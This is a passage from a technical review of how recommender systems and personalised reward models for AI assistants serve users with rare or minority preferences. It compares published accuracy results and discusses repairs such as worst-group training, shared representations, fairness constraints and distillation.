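Other studies also found that activity matters. *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) found that a small minority of very active users got significantly better recommendations than other users on three Amazon datasets. In *CPFair* (2022), two neural recommenders scored close to 1.0 for active users and about 0.6 for inactive ones, with scores scaled so that 1 was the best result. *Evaluating and Addressing Fairness Across User Groups in Negative Sampling* (2023) examined the effect of contrasting each chosen item with more unchosen ones during training. This improved average accuracy, and the most active users always gained, but the least active often gained little or got worse recommendations than before.

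Inactive users are usually the majority. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), for example, counts only the top 5 percent of users as active. Each inactive user therefore supplies little data, although as a group they may supply a great deal. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because users with few ratings are harder to predict, but poor recommendations also give users less reason to keep using the service.

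People with niche tastes also get less accurate recommendations, even in studies where their group is as large as the others. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (Kowald, Schedl and Lex, 2019) grouped Last.fm users by how far their listening departed from the most popular music, and the group furthest from it got significantly worse recommendations than the others. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (Kowald, 2025) extended the comparison to films and anime. Each dataset had three groups of 1,000 users, sorted by their inclination towards popular items.

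The group least interested in popular items had the largest prediction error in all three domains, with both algorithms tested. On films, one algorithm's predictions were off by 0.80 stars for this group and 0.72 for the group that most liked popular films. The niche group's error was modestly higher than the popular group's in every test, by 3 to 11 percent. On music, however, the middle group had the smallest error. Neophytou and colleagues found a different pattern on Last.fm, where people with very popular and very unusual tastes both did better than those in between. They suspect that fans of unusual music are easier to predict because they keep returning to the same artists.

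A shortage of niche users' own data probably doesn't explain the errors in their recommendations. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found that niche users in popular benchmark datasets were very active more often than chance would predict, and mainstream users less often. But there can still be too little data from other users about the items niche users like. Kowald's film dataset averages 184 ratings per film, whereas the music dataset averages only 11 per artist, and obscure artists have fewer still. A fan of obscure bands may supply thousands of plays and still get poor recommendations because hardly anyone else has played those bands.

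*Leave No User Behind* (2021) describes two ways a user can be outside the mainstream. Some users like items that few people try, and others dislike what most people like, or the reverse. More data from other fans would help a system recommend an obscure band, but it would not stop the system from recommending a film that nearly everyone loves to someone who would hate it, unless the system also used what it knew about that person.

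Not every study finds that niche users are worse off. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) simulated listeners on Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music and found no reliable evidence that the services pushed any group towards music more popular than its members liked. *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Daniil, Cuper and colleagues, 2024) re-examined three earlier studies of the same question. Those on films and books had found that niche users were pushed hardest towards popular items, while the one on music had found no clear difference between groups. The paper traced much of the disagreement to how each study ran its tests. However, both papers measure how popular the recommended items are, and a system can recommend popular items to someone and still predict their choices well.

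### Removing the majority from the data

Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test of the two causes in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*. They trained recommenders on data from users of all ages, then again on children's data alone. Removing adults' data should improve children's recommendations if adults' tastes are the problem, but worsen them if the problem is too few examples, because most of the data came from adults. For films, the training set shrank from 5,949 users to 218.

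The table shows children's nDCG scores. One recommender simply offers everybody the most popular items, and the other, called iALS, adapts to each user.

| Domain | Most popular items, all ages | Most popular items, children only | Personalised, all ages | Personalised, children only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.292 | 0.197 |
| Music | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| Books | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.106 | 0.034 |

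Removing the adults' data had opposite effects on the two recommenders. The list of popular items, the simplest form of aggregation, suited children better, although the improvement for books was not statistically significant. The personalised recommender got worse, losing a third of its score for films and two-thirds for books. It can learn from adults who share a child's tastes and give little weight to those who don't, so the majority's data helped more than it hurt.

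By contrast, the earlier study *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents* (Schedl and Bauer, 2017) found that tailoring music recommendations to age groups improved them for every group up to 18 but made them worse for adults. Whether tailoring helps or hurts a group may depend on how much data the group has.

Children were not always at a disadvantage, even when the personalised recommender used everyone's data. On films, it scored 0.292 for children and 0.322 for mainstream adults. On music, it scored 0.038 for children and 0.030 for mainstream adults, though children made up only about 18 percent of the users in that test. Children listened to more music than adults did, and the songs they played were more popular. On books, the difference in accuracy was not significant, but the genres recommended to children matched their past reading less well. Small numbers alone evidently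 did not make a group hard to predict, and a system could suit the same group well in one domain and badly in another.

### What carries over to assistant answers

A choice between two answers is in some ways better evidence of preference than a click. Someone who never played a song may dislike it or may never have heard of it, but someone comparing two answers has seen both. The popularity correction that reversed some of Ekstrand and Pera's results therefore has no direct counterpart in a comparison dataset.

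Chatbot answers also differ from films in that most have only one reader, while thousands of people rate the same film. A reward model has to score new text from its content, so it cannot give an answer a lower score merely because few people have seen it. The closest equivalent to an obscure band is a quality in answers that few users care about, which the model may never have learned to detect.

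The biggest difference is that most recommenders keep a record for each user, while a standard reward model treats all users alike. This probably explains why activity predicts accuracy so well in recommender systems but hardly at all in Pick-a-Pic, since a person's history can improve predictions for that person only if the model uses it. A shared reward model is more comparable to the list of popular items, which served children worse when adults were in the data. This result and the Jester result suggest that conflicting tastes cause more of the error in shared models than a shortage of comparisons from the affected users. In personalised models, accuracy should depend much more on how much data each user supplies and on whether other people in the data share that user's tastes.

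A gap between groups can also come from differences in what people ask. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* describes a study of a search engine in which older users seemed more satisfied than younger ones. When the researchers compared only similar searches, the differences by age and gender nearly disappeared, because younger people had been making harder searches. Some of the gaps in PRISM, where participants wrote their own requests, could arise the same way.

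None of these studies ran the deletion test on real people's choices between assistant answers. The Community Alignment dataset would allow it, because at least ten people judged the answers to each of its shared requests. Researchers could use those judgments to estimate how widely each participant's tastes are shared, then delete comparisons from only some participants and see whose choices the model predicts less accurately.

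## Whether learning from a few examples works for users with unusual preferences

A personalised model has to predict a new user's choices before that user has made any, so it starts from what other people chose. This suits users with common tastes, but users with uncommon tastes have to make enough choices to outweigh that starting point, even when the model already has a feature for what they care about.

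Suppose people choose poetic answers over plain ones 30 percent of the time on average, and the model gives this starting belief as much weight as k comparisons. A new user, Cara, chooses the poetic answer 70 percent of the time. After she has made n comparisons, the model's estimate of her rate is, on average,

estimated rate = (0.3k + 0.7n) / (k + n)

The estimate passes 50 percent only when n is larger than k. Until then, the model predicts that Cara will choose the plain answer and is right 30 percent of the time. After that, it predicts the poetic answer and is right 70 percent of the time. For a typical user, who chooses the poetic answer 30 percent of the time, the model is right 70 percent of the time from the start.

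Luck also matters with so few comparisons. If k is 10, the chance that the model favours the right answer for Cara is 17 percent after five comparisons, 52 percent after 10 and 83 percent after 20. For the typical user, it stays above 99 percent.

More generally, the number of comparisons a user needs is

k × (0.5 − average rate) / (user's rate − 0.5)

If other people chose poetic answers only 10 percent of the time, Cara would need 2k comparisons instead of k. If they chose them 30 percent of the time and Cara always did, she would need only 0.4k. Simulated users usually don't contradict themselves, so tests with them can make learning from a few examples look faster than it would be with people.

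The best value of k depends on how much people differ. Under a standard statistical model, k should be about 4 if people's rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 20 if the standard deviation is 10 points. The model therefore takes longest to adapt to an unusual user when nearly everyone else is alike. Also, only pairs that differ in the relevant style count. If one pair in four does, Cara must make 80 comparisons to supply 20 useful ones. The starting belief is still useful, because a model without one would predict most new users' choices less accurately.

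### Accuracy by support rate

The most direct measurements of how existing methods treat such users come from *PAFO*, published in June 2026. It compares an ordinary shared reward model with three personalised methods: VPL, GPO and P-RLHF. VPL and GPO work from examples of a user's choices, while P-RLHF learns a vector for each user during training. The agreement rates were as follows, in percent:

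| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 57 | 88 | 31 | 79 |
| VPL | 50 | 87 | 31 | 77 |
| GPO | 34 | 89 | 34 | 78 |
| P-RLHF | 70 | 89 | 70 | 78 |

All the users were simulated. In Personal-LLM, ten existing reward models had scored eight answers to each request. Each simulated user was a set of weights on those ten models, and always preferred the answer with the highest weighted score to the one with the lowest. Each of the 100 users had 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing.

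Personal-LLM defined the minority as the 15 users with the lowest support rates. A user's support rate is the share of other users who would have made the same choice, averaged over all of that user's choices.

DSP has answers to each request in five styles: academic, business, entertainment, literary and plain. Each of 500 simulated users had one favorite style and always preferred it to a randomly chosen alternative. The majority consisted of the 60 percent of users who preferred the academic style and the 25 percent who preferred the business style. The minority was the remaining 15 percent, split equally among the other three styles.

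A perfect shared model on DSP would rank the academic style first, the business style second and the other three equally. It would correctly predict 93 percent of the majority's choices and 25 percent of the minority's. VPL and GPO scored 31 and 34 percent for the minority, much closer to 25 percent than to what a personalised model should achieve. They had apparently learned little about individual users beyond what a shared model would capture.

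For minority users, P-RLHF scored 38.2 points higher than the shared model on DSP and 13.7 points higher on Personal-LLM, with almost no change for the majority. It still scored 9 and 19 points lower for the minority than for the majority. A version trained further on minority users alone reached 83 and 87 percent for them but scored lower for the majority, which suggests that the minority's choices were not inherently hard to predict.

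*PAFO* gives an example of the remaining errors. A simulated user who liked literary answers asked for three things needed for a successful job hunt. One answer was a rhyming poem, and the other was a numbered list in the voice of "an experienced researcher". The P-RLHF model scored the poem 3.8 points lower than the list, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 2 percent chance that this user would choose the poem.

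The researchers also fitted a line to each user's accuracy against that user's support rate. On Personal-LLM, the slope was 0.77 for the shared model, 0.74 for VPL, 0.80 for GPO and 0.52 for P-RLHF. With a slope of 0.77, a user whose support rate is 10 points lower has an expected accuracy 7.7 points lower. A slope of 0 would mean accuracy did not depend on how common a user's preferences were. Predicting each user's choices by copying another user picked at random would give a slope of 1, and GPO's slope was not far from that. On DSP, the slopes were between 0.64 and 0.68 for the shared model, VPL and GPO, and 0.24 for P-RLHF.

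Every user supplied the same number of comparisons, so the gap cannot come from some individuals supplying less data than others. But minority users had fewer others who shared their style. Each rare DSP style had only 25 users, who supplied 500 training comparisons in total, while the academic style had 300 users and 6,000 comparisons. The experiment does not show whether adding more minority users would help if their share stayed at 5 percent.

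The 100 users in the Personal-LLM test were close to copies of roughly ten types, because the researchers drew the weights in a way that put nearly all of a user's weight on one of the ten reward models. The 15 minority users probably represent only one or two of those types. The minority results also come from just 300 test comparisons, so chance could explain much of the difference between VPL and the shared model (6.3 points before rounding), though not GPO's much lower score.

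Real users may also differ less in support rate. The five Reddit annotators that Dong and colleagues studied each agreed with the majority vote between 81 and 87 percent of the time. Agreement with the majority is not quite the same as support rate, but if support rates had a similar range, a slope of 0.77 would imply a gap of less than 5 points. *PAFO* acknowledges that its researchers did not check the unfairness with people.

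### Two results for the same method

Dong and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about GPO. They also used Personal-LLM, but with eight reward models standing in for users. They tested how well several methods adapted to new users. GPO predicted 83 percent of new users' choices after 30 comparisons from each, and 85 percent after 100 or 300. A separate model trained on all of a new user's data, which they treated as the upper bound, also scored 85 percent.

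Simpler approaches did not help. A shared model scored 74 percent. Borrowing the model of the most similar existing user gave 73 to 75 percent, and briefly retraining the shared model on the new user's comparisons gave 71 to 73 percent. Borrowing is an especially poor option for someone with unusual tastes, because even the most similar existing user may be very different from them.

The two studies' averages for GPO are close. In *PAFO*, GPO averaged 81 percent over all 100 users because 85 of them were in the majority, whose choices it predicted well. Dong and colleagues averaged over all their new users and did not report results for the unusual ones separately. A shared model correctly predicted 74 percent of these new users' choices, so the typical new user cannot have been in the minority by *PAFO*'s definition, which requires disagreeing with the majority vote more than half the time.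 If GPO predicted only 34 percent of choices for 15 percent of users but 94 percent for the rest, its average would still be 85 percent.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* has the same limitation. In a Personal-LLM simulation with the same setting for drawing users' weights, its method predicted new users' preferences better than rival methods after one comparison from each user. One comparison can reveal little about a person, so much of that accuracy must come from a good starting belief. In a test on PRISM's participants, the learned preference patterns were distributed similarly among new users and those in the training data. This result is reassuring for most new users, but it doesn't show how well the method works for someone who fits none of the patterns.

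Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Dong and colleagues also tested users who were in the training data and reported results for each of them. User 8 was the minority user, whose choices matched the majority vote only 33 percent of the time. The table shows accuracy in percent for that user and for the two users on whom GPO did worst:

| Method | User 2 | User 7 | User 8 (minority) | Average of all eight |
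|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 82 | 58 | 35 | 72 |
| VPL | 82 | 58 | 35 | 72 |
| Separate model for each user | 80 | 73 | 71 | 81 |
| P-RLHF | 83 | 88 | 57 | 84 |
| GPO | 46 | 49 | 81 | 72 |

GPO served the minority user best, but did worse than a coin flip for users 2 and 7. Its average was no higher than the shared model's. GPO seems to work for some users and fail for others more than it favors the majority.

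The amount of training data may explain part of the difference between the studies. In *PAFO*, GPO learned how people's examples relate to their later choices from only 2,000 comparisons. When Dong and colleagues varied the amount of training data, GPO's average accuracy for known users rose from 72 percent with 1,000 comparisons to 81 percent with 100,000. A new user may need to supply only 30 comparisons once GPO has been trained on many thousands from other people.

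Dong and colleagues also tested GPO on P-SOUPS, a dataset of simulated users who disagreed about nearly everything, with opposite wishes about expertise, detail and style. GPO was right 49 to 51 percent of the time, however much data it had. With 50,000 comparisons, separate models reached 80 percent and P-RLHF 86 percent. On the choices of the five Reddit annotators, who were real people, GPO scored 59 percent with the most data, below the shared model's 64 percent. GPO's success with new users therefore depended on the dataset as well as on the number of examples.

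The results for the other methods are easier to reconcile. In both studies, P-RLHF predicted minority users' choices much better than a shared model did, but less well than it predicted other users' choices. VPL's accuracy matched the shared model's for all eight users to the nearest percentage point, so it presumably did not use the code that describes each user. That could also explain its low scores for minority users in *PAFO*. Poddar and colleagues found large gains with VPL, but on pairs they had selected because users disagreed about them.

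Training a separate model for each user keeps the majority's preferences from influencing the predictions, and it raised accuracy for user 8 from 35 to 71 percent. But a separate model can't learn from other users' choices. Separate models averaged 74 percent accuracy with 1,000 training comparisons and 86 percent with 100,000. Few real users will ever make that many choices, so this option helps people with unusual preferences only if they supply far more data than most users do.

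### Personalised predictions for real people

The gains from personalisation are much smaller when the choices come from real people. Cai and colleagues tested several methods on PRISM, training on half of 1,287 participants and adapting to the other half with about three conversations each. For these new users, a shared model and GPO were each right 64.2 percent of the time, VPL 64.0 percent, and the reward-feature method from Bose and colleagues 63.1 percent. Cai and colleagues' own method, which learns starting weights designed to adapt quickly, was right 65.2 percent of the time.

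On Reddit summaries, the shared model scored 67.8 percent and the best method scored 69.6 percent with 50 comparisons from each new annotator. Either people's preferences differ less than simulations assume, or the methods need more examples to detect the differences.

Cai and colleagues also looked at the people whose preferences each method predicted worst. With one version of their method, accuracy on PRISM was 38 percent for the worst-predicted tenth of new users, 44 percent for the worst fifth and 53 percent for the worst half. They attribute such drops to unusual or inconsistent preferences. But they chose these groups by test results, so some people are in the worst tenth partly by chance.

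Chance could account for nearly all of the drop. Participants had about three test conversations each, and PRISM conversations average 3.4 turns, so suppose each person had ten test comparisons. Even if the model's true accuracy were 65 percent for everyone, its measured accuracy would average about 37 percent for the worst-scoring tenth of participants, 44 percent for the worst fifth and 53 percent for the worst half. The published figures are almost the same, so they aren't good evidence of whether the method fails people with unusual preferences.

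The Reddit data are better suited to this question because each of the 40 annotators had nearly 1,900 test comparisons. Cai and colleagues found sharp drops for the worst-predicted annotators there as well, and chance can explain little of that. Some of those annotators may have answered less consistently. Sorting people by support rate, as in *PAFO*, would be more informative than sorting them by the model's errors.

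### PRISM-X

All of these studies test predictions of recorded choices. In *PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, Kirk and colleagues instead asked whether people prefer an assistant trained to suit them. The 530 PRISM participants who returned for the experiment came from 52 countries, and each compared four unlabelled assistants:

- The generic assistant was an ordinary version of Llama with 8 billion parameters.
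- The pooled assistant was the same model after training on all PRISM participants' choices together.
- The personalised assistant had the same training plus a learned vector for each participant, using the P-RLHF method.
- The prompted assistant received a written description of the participant, containing either demographics alone or a summary of past preferences as well.

Participants held four rounds of conversation, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they sent one opening message to all four assistants and chose the best reply. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes before ranking them and rating them out of 100.

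People chose the personalised assistant's opening reply 31.8 percent of the time, compared with 28.5 percent for the pooled assistant, 22.0 percent for the generic assistant and 17.7 percent for the prompted assistant. After the full conversations, they rated the personalised assistant 5.8 points and the pooled assistant 4.3 points above the generic one. The personalised assistant's 1.5-point ratings lead over the pooled one was statistically significant, but its lead in how often people ranked it first was not. Across the full rankings, the personalised assistant beat the pooled one in about 51 percent of head-to-head comparisons.

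So most of the benefit came from training on other people's choices. One possible reason is that PRISM contains only about six conversations per person, which may be too few to outweigh a common starting point. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled assistant can learn what people who ask certain kinds of question tend to prefer, so it may already adapt to participants who return to the same topics. That would help someone whose unusual tastes show in their questions, but not someone who asks ordinary questions and wants unusual answers.

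Kirk and colleagues compared the assistants across all participants without grouping participants by support rate, so the experiment does not show how well personalisation works for people with uncommon preferences. The small average gain of 1.5 points could mean that everyone gained slightly, that most people gained slightly more and a few were worse off, or that 5 percent of participants gained 30 points and everyone else gained nothing.

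Demographic comparisons would not answer the question either, because the returning participants included too few people from minority religions: eight Muslims, three Buddhists and two Hindus. All 530 had also supplied choices for the original training, so the experiment did not test adaptation to new users, for whom P-RLHF has only its common vector.

### Whether simulated users could fill the gap

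Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant, using the person's demographics and what they had written about their values and about a good assistant. The simulated user held its own conversations with the four assistants in one version and read the real participant's conversations in the other.

The simulations accurately reproduced people's average preferences among the four assistants. When simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the assistants in the same overall order as people did. When they read the real conversations instead, they put the pooled assistant slightly ahead of the personalised one, but the assistants' estimated popularity still correlated at 0.99 with the human result.

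The simulated users were much less accurate about individuals. They picked a participant's favourite assistant 40 percent of the time after reading that person's conversations, but only 32 percent of the time after holding their own, which is close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The order in which the assistants were listed also affected simulated users far more than it affected people. After holding their own conversations, simulated users ranked the first-listed assistant best 45 percent of the time and the last-listed one best 7 percent of the time.

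Simulated users also resembled one another more than real people did. They tended to discuss familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while real participants also raised abortion, immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The difference was greatest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people varied most. A researcher who relied on such simulations could correctly identify the most popular assistant but overlook the people it suited least.

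The simulated users in Personal-LLM and DSP disagree more predictably than real people do, because researchers gave them distinct preferences and made them follow those preferences every time. The simulations are good evidence that some personalised methods neglect rare preferences when users hold them consistently. They cannot show how many real users have preferences that rare, or how many comparisons a model would need from those users.

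## Whether the gap can be closed, and at whose expense

Researchers have tried to close the gap by changing the training objective, which parts of a reward model the groups share, or what information the model receives about the user. Whether this makes predictions less accurate for other users depends mostly on whether the revised model can distinguish between users. If it can't, and two groups want opposite answers, improving predictions for one group makes them worse for the other.

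Take the earlier 80/20 example, in which groups A and B want opposite answers. With unlimited data, the agreement rates would be as follows, in percent:

| Model | Group A | Group B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shared model | 90 | 10 | 74 |
| Shared model trained for the worse-off group | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model that knows the user's group | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Training for the worse-off group shifts the model toward B's answer until both groups have the same loss. The model then gives each answer a 50 percent chance, which amounts to guessing. The gap closes only because A loses as much accuracy as B gains. Both changes are smaller when the groups disagree less. If they want opposite answers on one pair in ten, A's agreement rate falls from 90 to 86 percent, B's rises from 82 to 86, and the average falls from 88.4 to 86.

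### Training on the worst-off group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all comparisons. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, instead minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise, over models, the largest L_g of any group g

where L_g is the average loss on group g's comparisons. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each comparison, it raises the weight of that person's group, by more if the loss was high, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Groups with high weights then have more influence on the next updates. The method trains an assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and adds the user's group to the request. The assistant can therefore treat groups differently, as in the last row of the table.

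In simulations with two groups, Ramesh and colleagues compared worst-group training with giving the smaller group more weight. Reweighting worked almost as well when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, reweighting had no effect, while worst-group training still helped.

They also used survey data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, training the assistant to prefer each country's most popular answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Worst-group training raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. The second and fifth groups started out worst. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had supplied the most data. In that case, giving more weight to countries with less data would have made the assistant less accurate for Japan.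 The test did not measure accuracy for people who disagree with most of their compatriots, because only the most popular answer counted as preferred.

A high loss can also be unavoidable. If a group's members pick their favoured answer 90 percent of the time, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.33. If they pick it only 60 percent of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.67. Worst-group training would keep adding weight to the less consistent group after the model had learned all it could about that group's preferences, to the other group's detriment. Ramesh and colleagues accept that the worst-group objective can be too conservative, and offer a setting that balances worst-group performance against average performance. How to choose that setting remains an open question.

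Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, tested a compromise. They trained assistants to match the survey answers of different countries or US demographic groups, and compared three ways of combining the groups' rewards: taking the average, taking only the lowest, or giving more weight to groups that had lagged so far. In the third method,

weight of group g ∝ e^((1 − h_g)/0.1)

where h_g is a running average of the group's past rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. A group at 0.7 gets 2.7 times the weight of a group at 0.8, but every group keeps some influence.

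When the assistants predicted how each country's answers were distributed, this weighting gave the highest average and the highest worst-group score for all three language models tested. Training only on the lowest reward did worse even for the worst-off group, presumably because it discarded information about good answers from the other groups' rewards. On the US data, however, the smallest model averaged 0.82 when trained on the lowest reward and 0.78 with the weighting. The tests also used another model's predictions of survey answers as targets, rather than choices that people had made.

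### Separate reward models for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues, who proved that one reward model cannot represent every group perfectly, proposed training a reward model for each group and then a single assistant for everyone. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, looks for the assistant that

maximises the smallest average reward r_u of any group u, minus β × distance from the starting assistant

At each step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the assistant's answers the lowest average score, and trains the assistant to raise that score.

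They tested MaxMin on their three pairs of simulated groups with opposing preferences. By each group's own preference, the resulting assistant beat its starting model 54.5 to 60 percent of the time. This assistant appears to have learned from groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal groups, not one trained on a 10:1 majority. MaxMin was ahead in all six of those comparisons, by 0.8 to 8 points, though each again used only 50 requests.

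A separate reward model for one group learns only from that group's comparisons, which is a problem when there are few. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the experiment in which a majority wants positive film reviews and a minority wants short ones. MaxMin, which is meant to protect the worst-off group, served the minority about as well as the majority only when the minority made up roughly 20 percent of the data, and it worked poorly when the minority was small.

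Their alternative applies the reward-feature idea to groups instead of individuals. The model learns the features from everyone's comparisons, and only the weights differ between groups. Training then favours the group with the lowest reward, as before. In one test, simulated users judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The majority mostly wanted brief solutions, while the minority mostly wanted solutions that ask guiding questions. The table shows each assistant's score by the minority's preferences. An assistant trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.41.

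| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Shared features helped most when the minority was small, and MaxMin did better when the minority was 15 percent or more. On a version of the film-review task, shared features did better at every minority size tested. MaxMin did better with a 1 percent minority than with a 5 percent one, so its scores must also vary for reasons other than scarce data.

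Mukherjee and colleagues prove a limit on their reward model's error that depends on the size of the whole dataset, not the size of the group. The limit can't hold for very small groups. If a group supplied no comparisons, nothing would determine its weights, however well the model had learned the features.

Both methods also have to decide which group is worst off by comparing scores from different reward models. Adding 10 to every score in one group's model would leave its predictions unchanged, yet the group would look better off and training would neglect it. Mukherjee and colleagues restrict the form of the reward model so that the comparison has a definite answer, but two groups with equal scores still may not be equally satisfied. Ramesh and colleagues compare losses that depend only on score differences, so adding a constant to one group's scores would not affect the comparison.

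### Constraints on the reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, limit the gap directly. Their method, FARO, calculates q_i, the average probability that the model gives to the answers people in group i chose. It then requires each group's q_i to lie within a set tolerance of a reference group's, and trains the reward model by

minimising average loss + Σ λ_i × (amount by which group i exceeds its tolerance)

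The penalty λ_i rises as long as group i is outside its tolerance. If every group is within 2 points of the reference group, no two groups can be more than 4 points apart. Choi and colleagues call this constraint demographic parity, but it comes close to requiring equal agreement rates. A second version applies the limit separately to pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly. A third applies it among people who share a trait that may legitimately matter, such as age for an educational chatbot.

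A constraint can't reliably equalise accuracy for a group too small to measure, because the margin of error in the method's guarantee shrinks only with the square root of the smallest group's size. PRISM's three Sikh participants supplied about 125 comparisons. For a group with that many, at 95 percent confidence, the relevant term is about 15 points before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

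Choi and colleagues trained models on PRISM but evaluated them on stereotypes and toxic language, not on agreement with PRISM's groups. One test uses questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text, to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. With the first constraint, the bias score of a small Gemma model fell from 14.7 to 6.8, while its accuracy barely changed, from 63.9 to 63.2 percent. They compared this model with the original language model, not with one trained on PRISM without constraints, so some of the improvement may have come from the training data.

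### Why equal scores are not equal accuracy

Li, Fang and colleagues, who measured the demographic gaps in PRISM, proposed a repair called FaRM. It starts with pairs of answers to controversial questions, which a language model wrote while imagining itself as a member of different groups. It then retrains an existing reward model to give the two answers similar scores, by minimising

(1 − λ) × average of (score of answer 1 − score of answer 2)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²

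The second term keeps the model close to its original state. Li, Fang and colleagues tried various values of λ and reported the best result for each of two reward models. The first row of the table shows the average agreement gap over nine demographic traits, in percentage points, and the other rows show scores on tests of general ability.

| | Llama, before | Llama, after | Gemma, before | Gemma, after |
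|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement gap | 5.5 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Chat | 91.6 | 81.8 | 94.4 | 88.8 |
| Difficult chat | 84.9 | 73.9 | 40.8 | 37.8 |
| Safety | 92.7 | 87.5 | 49.9 | 45.4 |
| Reasoning | 94.5 | 86.1 | 76.4 | 71.1 |

The Llama model's error rate in reasoning rose from 5.5 to 13.9 percent and all its other scores fell, though Li, Fang and colleagues call the compromise slight.

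The gap can shrink without the model predicting either group's preferences more accurately. Suppose religious users prefer a religious answer to a question about grief and secular users prefer a secular one. Giving both answers the same score stops the model from favouring either view, which is a reasonable aim for controversial questions. But the model then gives each answer a 50 percent chance of being preferred by any user, so it is right half the time for both groups. To predict each group well, it would have to score the religious answer higher when a religious user asks. Giving every answer the same score would close the gap but make the model useless, and Li, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this would be the best solution to their objective without the second term.

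The measured gap can't rule out that the repair made the model slightly less accurate for some groups. Several of PRISM's groups are so small that chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 3 points across the nine traits. The repaired model's 3.1-point gap is therefore about what one would expect from a model that served every group equally well, or from one that guessed at random. The model clearly wasn't guessing on the other tests, but a gap should always be reported with the agreement rates behind it. Li, Fang and colleagues write that agreement improved for groups the original model had served badly and could fall slightly for well-served ones.

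### Teaching one model from several specialists

The method in *PAFO* aims for a Pareto improvement, in which at least one group gains and no group loses. It starts with a personalised reward model of the P-RLHF type, trained on everyone, which serves as the majority's specialist. Further training on a minority's comparisons turns a copy into a specialist for that minority. A final model then learns from all the specialists by a technique called distillation. For each comparison, the specialist for that person's group supplies a probability, and the final model minimises

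α × loss on people's actual choices + (1 − α) × loss on the specialists' probabilities

If the literary specialist gives a poem a 90 percent chance of being chosen, the final model learns to predict about the same chance for that user, rather than learning only that the user picked the poem.

The table shows agreement rates in percent for the simulated users in the Personal-LLM and DSP datasets. Reweighting means giving the minority's comparisons more weight in training.

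| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Reweighting | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| *PAFO* | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

On DSP, reweighting raised the minority's agreement rate by 3.1 points and lowered the majority's by 2.0. Because the majority was much larger, overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Distillation helped both groups and raised overall accuracy by 1.0 point. Routing comparisons to the right specialist seems to matter, because distilling only the majority's model barely changed results for the minority.

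Reweighting compares better with distillation than this suggests. On Personal-LLM, reweighting also improved predictions for both groups, and the distilled model's lead for the minority was five of 300 test comparisons. The minority specialist models predicted minority preferences much better than the final distilled model did, so distillation gave those users only part of the possible improvement.

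Most of the improvement came before any of these repairs. On DSP, P-RLHF had already improved on a shared model by 38 points for the minority, and distillation added another 5. The majority lost almost nothing, because the model no longer had to give both groups the same scores.

### Repairs without group labels

The methods need different information about people, both while developers train a model and while users rely on it:

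| Method | Needed in training | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| Group robust preference optimisation | Each person's group | The user's group |
| MaxMin-RLHF | An ID for each person | Nothing |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Each person's group, or an ID | Nothing |
| FARO | Each person's group | Nothing, or the user's traits |
| FaRM | The group each answer represents | Nothing |
| *PAFO* | Each person's group and ID | The user's ID and past choices |

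A finished system that needs no information about its users is convenient and protects their privacy, but it treats everyone alike unless the request itself reveals what the user wants. It can find a compromise, such as a short and positive film review, but it can't give opposite answers to groups with opposing preferences.

MaxMin-RLHF trains without group labels by inferring the groups from people's choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. In a simulation with two sharply opposed groups, this sorted every user correctly after four rounds. Real people would be harder to sort, because they contradict themselves and may agree with one group about response length and another about religion. The developer also has to choose the number of groups,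 and if that number is too low, a small group could be merged into a larger one.

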